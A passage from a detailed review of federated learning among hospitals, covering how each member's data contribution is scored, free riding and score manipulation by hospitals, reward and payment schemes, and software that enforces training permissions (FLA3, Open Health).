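| 4 | 31.0% | 59.3% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 51.5% | 54.8% | 40.6% |
| 6 | 15.6% | 56.2% | 61.2% | 53.2% |

The first row is the most encouraging result here for recruiting a large hospital. The largest centre would have lost accuracy by joining with equal weights, but it gained 2.1 points with weights based on scores, and every other centre gained too. Weights based on the number of images might also have prevented the loss, since equal weights gave a centre with 351 training images as much influence as one with 9,930.

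Adjusting each centre's model to its score raised the correlation between what centres could do alone and what they received from 0.62 to 0.84, which Tastan and colleagues count as greater fairness. But centre 5 lost 14.2 points and centre 6 lost 8 compared with the version that only changed the weights. Making the results match the formula would therefore mean worse diagnoses for patients at the small centres, with no gain for the largest centre.

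Tastan and colleagues divided tuberculosis and normal chest X-rays among five simulated participants. The participant with an even mixture improved from 62.0% alone to 69.5% in the collaboration. The two with images of only one kind stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, although each held more of that kind than any other participant.

If a hospital's updates differ from everyone else's, FedCE would raise its weight and ShapFed would lower it. Which is right depends on why the hospital differs. It may have rare patients, whose data should count in training, or bad labels, which should not. The direction of the updates alone can't distinguish the two cases. The second part of FedCE can't either, because a good model also makes large errors when the labels are wrong. Jiang and colleagues leave noisy data to future work.

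### Whose patients are in the test set

Suppose a federation's model is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children, and a children's hospital then joins and raises accuracy for children to 90%. Average accuracy rises by 1.5 points if 5% of the test patients are children, and by 15 points if half are. A score based on average accuracy would therefore be ten times as high in the second case, even though the hospital's contribution is the same.

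Whoever chooses the test set largely decides what each hospital's data are worth. In KhademSohi and colleagues' method, the coordinator keeps a small test set on its own server. That would be awkward where the coordinator is also a member, as in most of the federations Kuo and colleagues heard about. Pandl and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing. Hospitals could do the same by testing models on site, but if every patient counts equally, the largest hospital's patients will dominate the result.

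Synthetic patients are a third possibility. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having each hospital train a program to generate artificial cases resembling its own and send them to the coordinator, with differential privacy as protection. These cases would probably be least realistic for rare diseases, where the program has few examples to learn from.

Scoring members without test cases avoids the argument over who owns the cases, but KhademSohi and colleagues warn that scores based on updates alone can misrepresent a member's real effect when members' data differ. In simulations by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, rankings from a method that compared the directions of whole models were almost unrelated to the Shapley rankings, with correlations of 0.00 on skin images, 0.08 on brain scans and 0.21 on lymph node tissue. ShapFed may do better because it uses only the last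 layer. Tastan and colleagues found that it followed the true Shapley values on chest X-rays more closely than a whole-model comparison did.

### Low scores for hospitals with rare patients

The children's hospital would score 1.5 points on a test set that reflected the federation's patients. A representative test set can therefore undervalue a hospital whose patients are few but poorly served by the model. If the federation also uses scores to choose who takes part in each round, the hospital may drop out of training, and the model will keep performing poorly for children. KhademSohi and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer tendency. To counter it, they pick members at random in some rounds and give a bonus to those that have seldom taken part. This keeps a hospital in the training but doesn't raise its score.

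Pandl and colleagues propose instead calculating two Shapley values for each institution, one for its effect on accuracy and one for its effect on bias, meaning the difference in performance between groups of patients. In the example, the gap between adults and children falls from 30 points to zero when the children's hospital joins. The hospital would earn little for average accuracy but a great deal for reducing bias.

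They tested the idea on three public collections totalling more than 700,000 chest X-rays. From each collection they created two artificial institutions and varied the proportions of women and men, or of younger and older patients, from an even mixture to complete separation. Institutions whose patients came mainly from one group made the model favour that group. The value of such an institution therefore depends on its partners. A hospital that treats mostly women would reduce bias in a federation with mostly male patients and increase it in one whose model already favours women.

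Pandl and colleagues found that a combined reward for accuracy and low bias encouraged contributions to both. Rewarding low bias alone could lead a federation to close the gap between adults and children by making the model worse for adults. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some scans, the reward systems also gave institutions a reason to keep their data accurate.

The proposal works better for large patient groups than for rare diseases. Sex and age divide patients into groups of thousands, so the accuracy gap between them is easy to measure. In a group of 20 patients with a rare tumour, one more correct diagnosis raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, so a hospital's score could depend on luck. The member hospitals also have to agree on which groups count, and each will prefer the groups it treats.

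### Raising the score without improving the model

Hospitals can influence many of these scores directly. Jiang and colleagues point out that a member could inflate its record count by repeating records. They simulated a free rider that copied a single image many times to get the federated model. A check based on updates and errors identified the free rider within ten rounds, regardless of which site it was. In one test, however, the unusual site 5 also had a fairly high reading of 0.03. The real free rider's reading was more than five times as high, but a federation that set its threshold too low could accuse an honest hospital with unusual patients.

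Another weakness of FedCE is that each hospital calculates its own score and sends it to the coordinator, so a dishonest hospital could report a higher one. A common test set can also be gamed if members can see it, because a hospital can train on the test cases and raise its score without improving the model for new patients.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, analyse this as a gap between the measured score and the outcome that matters, such as how well the model works in practice. They rate a scoring system by the largest gain in score a member can get per unit of harm to that outcome. They also estimate how much everyone loses when a given share of members manipulate their scores.

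One paper recommends keeping part of the test data private and concentrating audits on the members with the most opportunity to cheat. Penalties must be strong enough to deter manipulation, but not so harsh that they discourage legitimate cooperation or drive members away. In the paper's model, small changes in the rules can sometimes cause many members to leave one after another. The evidence comes from simulations and a set of clothing images, so setting penalties for hospitals is still a matter of judgement. A hospital that joined to keep outsiders away from its data may also object to audits, because someone would have to inspect its records or training logs.

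### Scores under secure aggregation

GTG-Shapley works by combining the updates of chosen groups of hospitals, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum of all the updates. A federation may therefore have to choose between protecting patients' privacy and measuring each member's contribution. Encryption like that in the Yidu Cloud system hides updates while the server combines them, but every joining order starts with a single hospital. Anyone who can read the model for that one-member group can work out the hospital's update.

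Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found a way to calculate contribution scores without revealing any hospital's individual update. After a round, each hospital has the starting model, the new federated model and its own update. Hospital A can add its update to the starting model to see what it would have achieved alone. It can also subtract its update from the new model to see what hospitals B and C would have achieved without it. Hospital A tests both resulting models on a common test set and reports only the performance figures.

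Fair-Private, one of two proposed scores, averages what a hospital achieves alone and what the federation loses without it, then scales the results so that they add up to the total. In the worked example, the averages are 15 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C, which add up to 29. Scaling them to add up to 30 gives 15.5, 10.3 and 4.1, very close to the Shapley values. But each hospital reports the figures that determine its own score and could exaggerate them.

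Everybody-Else, the second score, prevents this by using only the other hospitals' reports:

| Hospital reporting | Lead of the full model over this hospital alone | Performance without this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 14 | 26 |
| C | 26 | 26 |

A's score comes from the reports by B and C, which add up to 92. B's comes from A and C and adds up to 82, and C's comes from A and B and adds up to 70. Scaling these to a total of 30 gives the fourth row below:

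| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 15.3 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Removing one hospital at a time | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Fair-Private | 15.5 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 30 |
| Everybody-Else | 11.3 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 30 |

Everybody-Else ranks the hospitals correctly but makes their scores much closer together, because every report used for A's score also includes credit for B or C. If the hospitals split a €90,000 licence fee in proportion to these scores, C would get about €26,000 instead of the €13,000 that the Shapley value would give it.

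Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on simulated federations of nine hospitals. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched the exact Shapley ranking, where 1 means the same order:

| Images | Removing one hospital at a time | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain MRI | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Lymph node tissue | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

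Both new scores beat the older method on all three. They ranked contributors more accurately than they estimated the size of each share, especially Everybody-Else on the brain scans, where its error was nearly four times that of Fair-Private. Errors in size matter little for finding the weakest contributor but a lot for dividing money.

The rankings became less reliable as federations grew. Everybody-Else's correlations with Shapley values from rebuilt models were between 0.94 and 0.98 with six hospitals and between 0.84 and 0.87 with 15. They also fell when the hospitals had similar data. Scoring would therefore be hardest in federations like RACOON and the Cancer AI Alliance, although members whose contributions are similar also have less reason to want them scored.

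The scores can allow some of the checking that secure aggregation prevents. When one simulated hospital trained on deliberately wrong labels, it ranked last under both scores almost as often as under a method with access to every update. In another test, where some hospitals had many more wrong labels than others, weighting each hospital's updates by either score produced a better skin lesion model than weighting them equally.

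Everybody-Else drops the rule that a hospital contributing nothing must score zero. In one example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, such a hospital receives a quarter of the total. They accept this because a real free rider can disguise itself with random updates anyway, and they consider resistance to manipulation more useful. A large hospital that already worries about unequal benefit may disagree.

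The resistance is also incomplete, as Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital can lower the others' scores by reporting false figures, which raises its own because the scores add up to a fixed total. If C halved both of its reports in the example, the scores would become 10.3 for A, 8.8 for B and 10.9 for C, putting C first even though it is the weakest contributor. They suggest looking for suspicious reports or using the median report instead of the sum. With three hospitals, however, each score depends on reports from only two others, so the median is just their average and adds no protection.

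## What contributors are offered in return

A contribution score tells a hospital what its data added to the federated model, but gives it nothing in return. Whether joining is worthwhile depends on a calculation like this:

benefit of a better model + reward − cost − risk

A hospital has reason to join if it would be better off than by staying out. Suppose the federated model is right in 85% of cases, while a large hospital's own model is right in 84% and a small hospital's in 75%. Joining would improve accuracy by 1 percentage point for the large hospital and 10 for the small one. If each point is worth €20,000 to either hospital and joining costs each €60,000, including an allowance for legal risk, the large hospital would lose €40,000 by joining and the small one would gain €140,000.

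| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gain in accuracy | €20,000 | €200,000 |
| Cost and risk | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Result of joining | −€40,000 | €140,000 |
| Result of staying out but getting the model anyway | €20,000 | €200,000 |

The large hospital stays out, although the two would gain €100,000 in total if it joined. If the small hospital paid the large one between €40,000 and €140,000, both would be better off.

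The last row covers the case where other hospitals can train an equally good model and will give it to everyone. Each hospital is then €60,000 better off waiting, but if they all wait, nobody trains the model. This case is plausible because RACOON's left-out hospitals did about as well as members by combining the others' model with their own.

Real hospitals cannot fill in such a table with much confidence. The costs start with the first legal review, but Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) point out in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* that the benefits of taking part are often delayed, uncertain and shared with everyone else.

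### How free access can reduce the amount of data

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analysed how much data members would choose to produce. In their simplest example, accuracy rises with the number of records, m, but by less each time. With convenient numbers, the formula is

accuracy = 0.95 − 2/√m

Suppose the cost to a hospital of preparing one record equals the value it places on 1/64,000 of a unit of accuracy. A hospital working alone would stop at 1,600 records, where the gain in accuracy from the next record would be worth exactly the cost of preparing it. Its model would have an accuracy of 0.90, and subtracting the total preparation cost of 0.025 leaves a net benefit of 0.875.

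If three such hospitals all receive the model trained on everyone's records, they still prepare only 1,600 records in total. One hospital can prepare them all while the other two do nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when costs differ, only the hospital with the lowest cost contributes, which they call catastrophic free riding.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that free riding can waste even more effort when members have different data. In their example, two members both need labelled cases of two kinds, but each mostly sees a different kind. If each supplies one case, they will probably have both kinds. If one supplies nothing, the other must keep labelling until it finds the kind it rarely sees. At a hospital where 2% of patients have that kind, this takes 50 patients on average.

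These models describe the production of new data. Hospitals already have records from treating patients, so their closest equivalent is selecting and annotating those records.

### Better models for larger contributors

Karimireddy and colleagues propose making the accuracy of each member's model depend on its contribution. For the three hospitals, the coordinator would announce these rules in advance:

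1. A hospital that contributes up to 1,600 records receives only the model its own records could produce.
2. For each further record, it receives a model that is better by slightly more than the record costs.
3. Once these improvements reach the accuracy of the model trained on all the records, it receives that model.

| Arrangement | Records in total | Accuracy | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
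| Each hospital trains alone | 1,600 each, not shared | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| Everyone gets the shared model | 1,600 | 0.900 | 0.875 for the contributor, 0.900 for the others |
| Model depends on contribution | About 10,700 | 0.931 | 0.875 |

Each hospital now prepares about 3,560 records, and all three receive the best model. The threat of receiving a weaker model is enough to make them contribute, so the coordinator never has to hand one out.

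The last column shows why the scheme might still fail to recruit anyone. The hospitals are hardly better off than they would be alone, because the coordinator has used the benefit of collaboration to obtain more records. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the model's users benefit instead. That is good for patients, but a hospital with unresolved legal worries would have almost no benefit to weigh against them.

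The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that all members want the same model, that every record is equally useful, that members submit genuine data, and that the coordinator knows or can check what a record costs each member. The theory also leaves out privacy and rules that keep data on site. RACOON's groups had drawn their outlines differently, so their records were not interchangeable. Karimireddy and colleagues extend the scheme to hidden costs, but the coordinator must then give up part of the benefit to get honest answers.

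Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, start instead with parties that already hold data. They measure how much each party's data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, so the parties don't need to agree on test patients. They then calculate Shapley values and set the value of each party's model as

r = (φ/φ*)^ρ × v

Here φ is the party's Shapley value, φ* is the highest Shapley value in the group, and v is the value of a model trained on all the data. The parties choose ρ, a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much contributions matter. In one of Sim and colleagues' examples, two parties' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, which gives Shapley values of 5 and 3. The formula produces these rewards:

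| ρ | First party's model (7 alone) | Second party's model (5 alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |

If ρ were 1, the second party would receive a worse model than it could train alone, so the group has to set ρ to about 0.92 or less.

The first party's model is worth 8 whatever the group chooses, so grading the models does nothing for a large hospital that stays out because its own gain is too small. The large hospital in the opening example would still lose €40,000 if the small one received a weaker model. Grading could, however, persuade a hospital that objects to helping others more than itself. The 2019 paper *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* describes hospitals as worried that smaller ones with inferior data will freeload, and some of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees had similar concerns about competitors.

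Sim and colleagues produce a weaker model by adding random noise to the other parties' data before training, while leaving the recipient's own data intact. More noise makes the model less valuable. This method requires a trusted central party to hold everyone's data, an arrangement hospitals use federated learning to avoid.

The researchers tested the scheme by dividing datasets, including the records of 442 people with diabetes, among simulated parties. Most parties received a model that predicted better than their own. In the tests on diabetes and house prices, however, about 15% received one that predicted worse, because less uncertainty about the parameters does not always mean better predictions.

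A later version of the approach, *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024), lets parties protect their data with differential privacy. A party that accepts weaker protection gets a higher Shapley value, and the others' values fall. A hospital would therefore earn a better model by accepting more risk to its patients' privacy.

### The objection to giving patients a weaker model

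*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) objects to skewing a model's performance towards some hospitals because it punishes the patients of the others. Those hospitals would use a deliberately weaker model on patients who had no part in deciding what their hospital contributed.

A hospital may also contribute little for reasons unrelated to effort. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the example of three hospitals training a model to classify brain tumours. One is rural, sees fewer patients and cannot afford the best MRI scanners. The network could aim for equal care at all three, or reward the two city hospitals with a model that works best on their scans. The paper's training method can follow either principle, but the network has to choose which one.

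Some medical researchers reward centres according to their contribution. *FedCMC*, a 2025 model that assesses whether endometrial cancer has grown into the muscle of the womb, gives more weight to centres that contribute more, and those centres gained more from it. This approach can greatly disadvantage small centres, as it did in Tastan and colleagues' skin lesion experiment.

In defence of graded models, *A Framework for Incentivized Collaborative Learning* (2023) argues that rewards attract participants with good data, which improves the result for weaker participants too, if they are willing to pay. Karimireddy and colleagues can reply that nobody receives a weaker model if the threat of one persuades everyone to contribute enough. Their theory allows for a hospital whose records are expensive to prepare, but not for one that has no more patients with the disease.

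Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, delay updates to smaller contributors instead of giving them a permanently weaker model. Larger contributors receive the latest version more often, but all members eventually get equally good models. Patients at hospitals that contribute less would still have to wait for improvements, which may matter little if the model improves slowly but a great deal in an epidemic.

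Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Paid with Models* that a coordinator that can observe members' costs should give everyone the best model, because copies are free and the best model persuades members to contribute the most. Grading models by contribution becomes useful when members can hide their costs, because a hospital that can prepare data cheaply could otherwise pretend that its costs are high. A federation could therefore check members' staff hours and annotation costs instead of giving anyone a weaker model.

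The threat may also be hard to carry out. Once a better cancer model exists, withholding it saves no money, and a group of public hospitals would struggle to justify withholding it. If members expect the group to give in, the threat will not make them contribute more.

### Paying for contributions

Hospitals can be paid for their contributions, in which case they can all receive the same model. Sim and colleagues rejected this approach because hospitals mainly want better models, nobody has an obvious budget for the payments, and some members with valuable data could not afford to pay in.

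Procaccia and colleagues propose the simplest scheme, which reimburses each member for the data it supplies. In the opening example, the large hospital would get its €60,000 back and keep a benefit worth €20,000. They prove that members cannot gain by misrepresenting their data. The federation would still need to find the money and check the expenses.

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, compare two schemes in which the members pay one another. Under the first, each member ends up with a total benefit equal to its Shapley value. This can drive a useful member away, as an invented example with two hospitals shows. The figures are in thousands of euros:

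| Whose data train the model | Value to X | Value to Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Y's only | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Both | 70 | 64 | 134 |

X adds 70 if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 47. It receives a model worth 70 and pays Y 23, which leaves it with 47. X would do better alone, with a model worth 60, even though its data improve Y's model. Alkarmi and colleagues suggest that an upfront payment could cover the shortfall, which here would take at least 13.

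Their second scheme reimburses each member's costs and charges it according to how much it benefits from the data. They prove that, under mild conditions, no member does worse than it would alone. But each hospital's data must be useful to at least three members and harmful to none, and hospitals that label scans inconsistently might not meet the condition about harm. The final payments also no longer match the Shapley values.

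Pandl and colleagues calculated what a payment pool would mean for six simulated institutions with chest X-rays. Each institution deposits 10 units. The pool pays out more when the model is more accurate, shares the money by Shapley value and returns the rest equally. The table shows the average for the two institutions created from each collection:

| X-ray collection | Paid in after refund | Received | Net result |
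|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 6.33 | 6.98 | +0.65 |
| CheXpert | 6.33 | 4.96 | −1.37 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 6.33 | 7.05 | +0.72 |

The CheXpert institutions would lose money despite supplying data. But when Pandl and colleagues added two equal pools that rewarded low bias by sex and age, the same institutions received the most overall. A hospital's income could therefore depend as much on the federation's goals as on the hospital's own data.

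Institutions often earned less for accuracy when the model worked less well for their patients. Pandl and colleagues warn that this could leave those institutions with less money for equipment and so harm the same patients again. The payments also come after training, so a hospital cannot know when it joins whether it will gain or lose, which gives a cautious finance director another reason to hesitate.

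*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines money with graded rewards. The parties share their models' predictions on public data instead of model updates. Each party receives some of the combined predictions to improve its own model, and can buy more.

Suppose three hospitals contribute 50%, 30% and 20% of the total. The third would receive 20% of the predictions. If the full set of predictions is worth 1, the third hospital could pay 0.4 to raise its share to 70%, with 0.25 going to the first hospital and 0.15 to the second. It could buy the full set for 0.64. The option to pay helps a hospital with little data only if it has money.

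Most of these schemes need a way to measure contributions. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) pay participants when their reports agree more often than chance would predict, which avoids the need for a shared test set. One version compares whether two participants' updates would move each parameter up or down. Honest work earns the most if most participants are honest and their reports are better than random. Witt and colleagues tested the method on circuit board inspection and language models. The method might underpay a children's hospital whose honest updates differ from those of hospitals that treat adults.

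No hospital federation appears to have paid its members according to measured contributions, not even the one that uses Yidu Cloud's scores. The US National Cancer Institute's payments to its four centres are simpler, because nobody has to agree on what each centre's data are worth.

*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* warns that payment could lead managers to press clinicians to label data when they should be seeing patients. It also cites the concern that hospitals may "pay double", first by supplying data and then by paying to use the model.

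### Scientific credit in two large federations

Hospitals have joined large federations without being paid according to their contribution. The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) had 71 sites on six continents and trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. An earlier study, *Federated learning in medicine*, found that federated training among ten institutions could produce a model 99% as good as one trained on pooled data.

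FeTS gave sites software that drew a first outline of each tumour for specialists to correct, which reduced the work of taking part. It also offered scientific credit, and its main paper, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022), has more than 200 authors. The federated model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target, and 23% better for the whole tumour. These figures do not measure how much a site gained over a model trained on its own patients.

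The researchers released the FeTS model, so hospitals that had contributed nothing could use it too. Exclusive access therefore cannot explain why 71 sites took part. Authorship, interest in a rare disease and existing research contacts are more likely reasons, but nobody has measured how much each mattered.

EXAM, a federation of 20 institutions, provides better evidence of what members gained. Its model uses chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 will need. In 2021, Dayan, Roth and colleagues reported in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* that the model's average score was above 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, 16% higher than the average for local models. It also scored 38% higher than local models on a measure of how well a model works at other sites.

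Sites in EXAM that had seen few severe cases benefited markedly, because they had little data on such cases to train their own models. As in FeTS, researchers from the sites shared authorship. But EXAM began during a pandemic, when hospitals urgently needed its predictions and no single hospital had much experience with the disease. Credit alone might attract fewer hospitals to a routine project.

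### Use of an existing model in exchange for training

In September 2025, the drug company Eli Lilly opened TuneLab, which gives biotechnology companies access to models trained on Lilly's research data. Lilly says the data cost more than $1 billion to produce. The companies pay no fee, but in return they help improve the models by training them on their own data through federated learning.

A small company can use a working model immediately instead of waiting to see whether a federation produces one. Lilly, which supplied most of the original data, gains access to kinds of molecules it has not tested. Circle Pharma and insitro were among the first partners, and Lilly later arranged access through Schrödinger's drug design software. These agreements show demand for the models, but not how many companies have completed training or how much the models have improved as a result.

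A teaching hospital could make a similar offer to smaller hospitals by letting them use its model if they train it on their patients' data. The model would learn from patients of kinds the teaching hospital rarely sees, which might be worth more to that hospital than a slightly higher average accuracy. The smaller hospitals would have to accept that the teaching hospital sets the terms.

### Whether rewards change who takes part

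Much of the research on incentives calculates what participants would do if they weighed costs and benefits as the theory assumes. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026), for instance, estimates the cost of recruiting ten simulated participants for 100 rounds. Each participant names a price, and the coordinator accepts the participants who offer the best quality for the money until its budget runs out.

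| Participation | Total budget |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68 |
| 30% | 259 |
| 50% | 523 |
| 80% | 1,055 |

The budget has no currency because the researchers drew the prices at random from 0.5 to 1.5. Participation in this auction cannot exceed 90% because the first rejected bid sets the price for the others. The table is useful for comparing payment rules, but not for estimating how many hospitals would accept a given sum. A hospital whose lawyers object to sharing updates may refuse any payment.

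Hospitals took part in FeTS and EXAM, but neither had a comparison group that received a different offer. The closest experimental evidence concerns researchers who publish their data. The 2017 review *What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?* by Rowhani-Farid, Allen and Barnett found only one incentive that anyone had tested, a badge that a journal prints on articles whose authors have made their data public.

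The share of articles reporting open data in the journal *Psychological Science* rose from under 3% before it introduced open-data badges in 2014 to 39% in the first half of 2015. Similar journals without badges showed no such rise. But the badges may not have caused all of the rise, because the journal changed other publication rules at the same time and may have attracted authors who already favoured open data.

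*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial at the medical journal that found no such effect. The researchers offered authors a badge for 80 articles and made no offer for another 80. Authors shared two datasets in each group. The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 9.0, so the trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

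Badges are also a much weaker reward than a better model, authorship or money. The researchers offered badges in the trial could often decide for themselves, whereas a hospital needs its lawyers, IT staff and managers to agree. A federation could run a more relevant test by offering a reward to a random half of the hospitals it invites and counting how many in each half complete a training run. Even a network as large as RACOON would have only 19 hospitals in each half, and a difference of 10 participants with the reward and 6 without it could easily be due to chance. Several federations would have to run the same trial to get a clear answer.

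## Permissions enforced by software

A hospital attracted by the rewards may still worry that other members will break the terms once training begins. If its ethics approval for a study expires on 30 June and nobody tells the engineers, its server will keep training in July. Software can block the training request before anything runs, whereas a contract lets members complain only afterwards.

### FLA3: a check before every round

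*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes FLA3, an extension of the open-source framework Flower. The three As stand for authentication, authorisation and accounting. The group developed FLA3 with BloodCounts!, an international consortium that studies routine blood tests. To explain why they built it, they give the example of an expired ethics approval, which they write could invalidate all of a study's results.

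The hospital's server and the coordinator's server authenticate each other with digital certificates that prove which institution each belongs to. A certificate does not give permission to train. A policy engine on the coordinator's side authorises an action only if the study's approval is still valid, the hospital is a current member of that study, and its role allows the action. Participants may train and test a model, while observers may only test it.

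Take a study with approval until 31 December. Hospital A is a participant for the whole year, B is a participant until 30 June, and C is an observer for the whole year. On 1 July, the engine would decide as follows:

| Request | Study valid | Current member | Role allows it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A asks to train | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| B asks to train | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
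| C asks to train | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| C asks to test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| A asks to train but omits the study's identifier | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Deny |

The last row shows a rule called failing closed, which means the engine refuses if it cannot check a condition. The engine repeats the checks in every round before combining the updates, so it excludes B's updates in July even if B's certificate still works.

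For accounting, the engine logs each decision with the facts it checked, and can sign the entry digitally. Changing a signed entry later invalidates its signature. But signatures cannot show that an entry is missing, so hospitals still have to trust the coordinator to keep a complete log. MELLODDY's optional distributed ledger would have spread that trust across several parties by giving each a copy of the log.

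The rules cover who may train, in which study and when, but not what the training code does or whether participants report their updates honestly. People also have to translate ethics approvals and contracts into rules by hand, and the software would enforce any mistakes they make.

### From test requests to patients' records

Zhang and colleagues installed FLA3 at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Hospital servers start every connection, so IT staff do not have to open the firewall to incoming traffic. The researchers sent the policy engine 47 test requests, including 19 designed to bypass the rules with missing, duplicated or malformed information. It made the expected decision every time.

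In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested how well models could predict iron deficiency from routine blood counts, using 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donation centres. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the average score rose from 0.845 for local models to 0.872 for federated ones, the same as for a model trained on pooled data. Scores rose at 24 centres and fell slightly at the other, which had the best local model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcing permissions does not harm accuracy. This is expected, because the checks only determine whose updates enter the average.

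When these results appeared in March 2026, live training was still waiting for institutional approvals, which FLA3 can check before every round but cannot obtain.

In May, *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026) reported live results from a model trained on records at Amsterdam University Medical Centre and NHS Blood and Transplant, the English blood service. If a site tries to send parameters outside its assigned time window, FLA3 blocks them before they leave the site and logs the rule and the time.

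Federated averaging gave each site a worse model than it could train alone. Amsterdam had about 1.4 times as many training samples as the blood service, and its hospital patients differ greatly from healthy blood donors. Iron deficiency appeared in 2.8% of Amsterdam's training samples, compared with 19.5% of the blood service's. FedMAP, a method that gives each site its own version of the model and does not weight sites by sample count alone, raised the score from 0.947 to 0.959 in Amsterdam and from 0.856 to 0.867 at the blood service. A federation that enforces every permission correctly can therefore still leave its members worse off if it combines their updates badly.

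Growth has been slower than planned. Flower (2025), the company behind the framework, announced in March 2025 that 20 hospitals would join the BloodCounts! network by the end of that year and that the network would reach 108 hospitals in 2026. The live training reported in May 2026 covered two sites, both in the consortium that developed FLA3. This training shows that the permissions can work with real records, but it did not test whether they would persuade reluctant hospitals outside the consortium to take part.

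### Open Health: separate permissions to contribute and to use

Open Health, a system from University College London, has separate permissions for sending updates and for using the finished model. It builds on a design that Fenoglio and Treleaven compare to a passport in *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2026). The passport admits a participant to a shared training session, while each hospital's own access system, like a staff badge, controls what people may do inside.

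Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026), in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration*, describe the process in Open Health:

1. The members agree on terms, and enough of them approve a digital record of those terms.
2. An authorised issuer gives each participant a signed token that lists what it may do, for what purpose and with which data.
3. The participant attaches the token to each request and signs the request with a private key. A thief who has only the token cannot use it.
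4. A gateway compares the request with the token and the current terms, and returns ALLOW or DENY before the request reaches the training software.
5. The gateway signs a record of the decision, including who asked, for what, the reason and the version of the rules.

The researchers tested this with three simulated hospitals, A, B and C, and PathMNIST, a public collection of small images of bowel tissue. A and B were full members. C was a "sponsored contributor" that could submit updates but had no right to use the resulting model. In both cancer-related classes, A and B each had 5% of the images and C had 90%. In the six other classes, A and B each had 30% and C had 40%.

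The table shows recall, the share of images of a given tissue type that the model recognises:

| Tissue | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-related classes, average | 50.2% | 67.4% |
| Connective tissue around the cancer | 19.5% | 39.9% |
| Cancerous lining of the bowel | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Other classes, average | 85.5% | 86.3% |

The gain on cancer comes from how the researchers divided the images, and they do not count it as evidence that the permissions worked. Their evidence comes from testing six kinds of request. The gateway allowed a member's normal request and C's update. It denied C's attempt to use the model, a request for tissue types outside the token's scope, a request signed with the wrong key, and a token from another federation. The median time to allow a request was 1.2 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a training round, but the researchers measured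 only one request at a time.

No institution had to negotiate an agreement or decide whether to join, and both matters were outside the study's scope. The researchers have not yet evaluated how to revoke a permission or recover from a stolen key, which hospitals would want to know before relying on the system.

### Why would a hospital accept C's position?

C supplied most of the cancer images but received no right to use the model. A real hospital with such valuable data could demand much better terms. By contrast, the drug companies in the AI Structural Biology consortium agreed that only those that help train a model receive it.

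Some institutions might still accept C's role. A tissue bank has samples but no patients to diagnose, so payment or authorship could be worth more to it than the model. A hospital might start as a contributor while its lawyers settle the terms for clinical use. The members could then issue it a second token without changing anyone else's rights. Fenoglio and colleagues present C's role as a way for a federation to grow without making every newcomer a full member. That mainly helps A and B, who get the data without sharing the benefits.

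The members could also offer C partial access. In another test, the researchers let an AI agent turn a restricted result into a blurred image with a rough indication of the prediction's accuracy. Someone who wasn't allowed to see the original could see this version under a separate permission.

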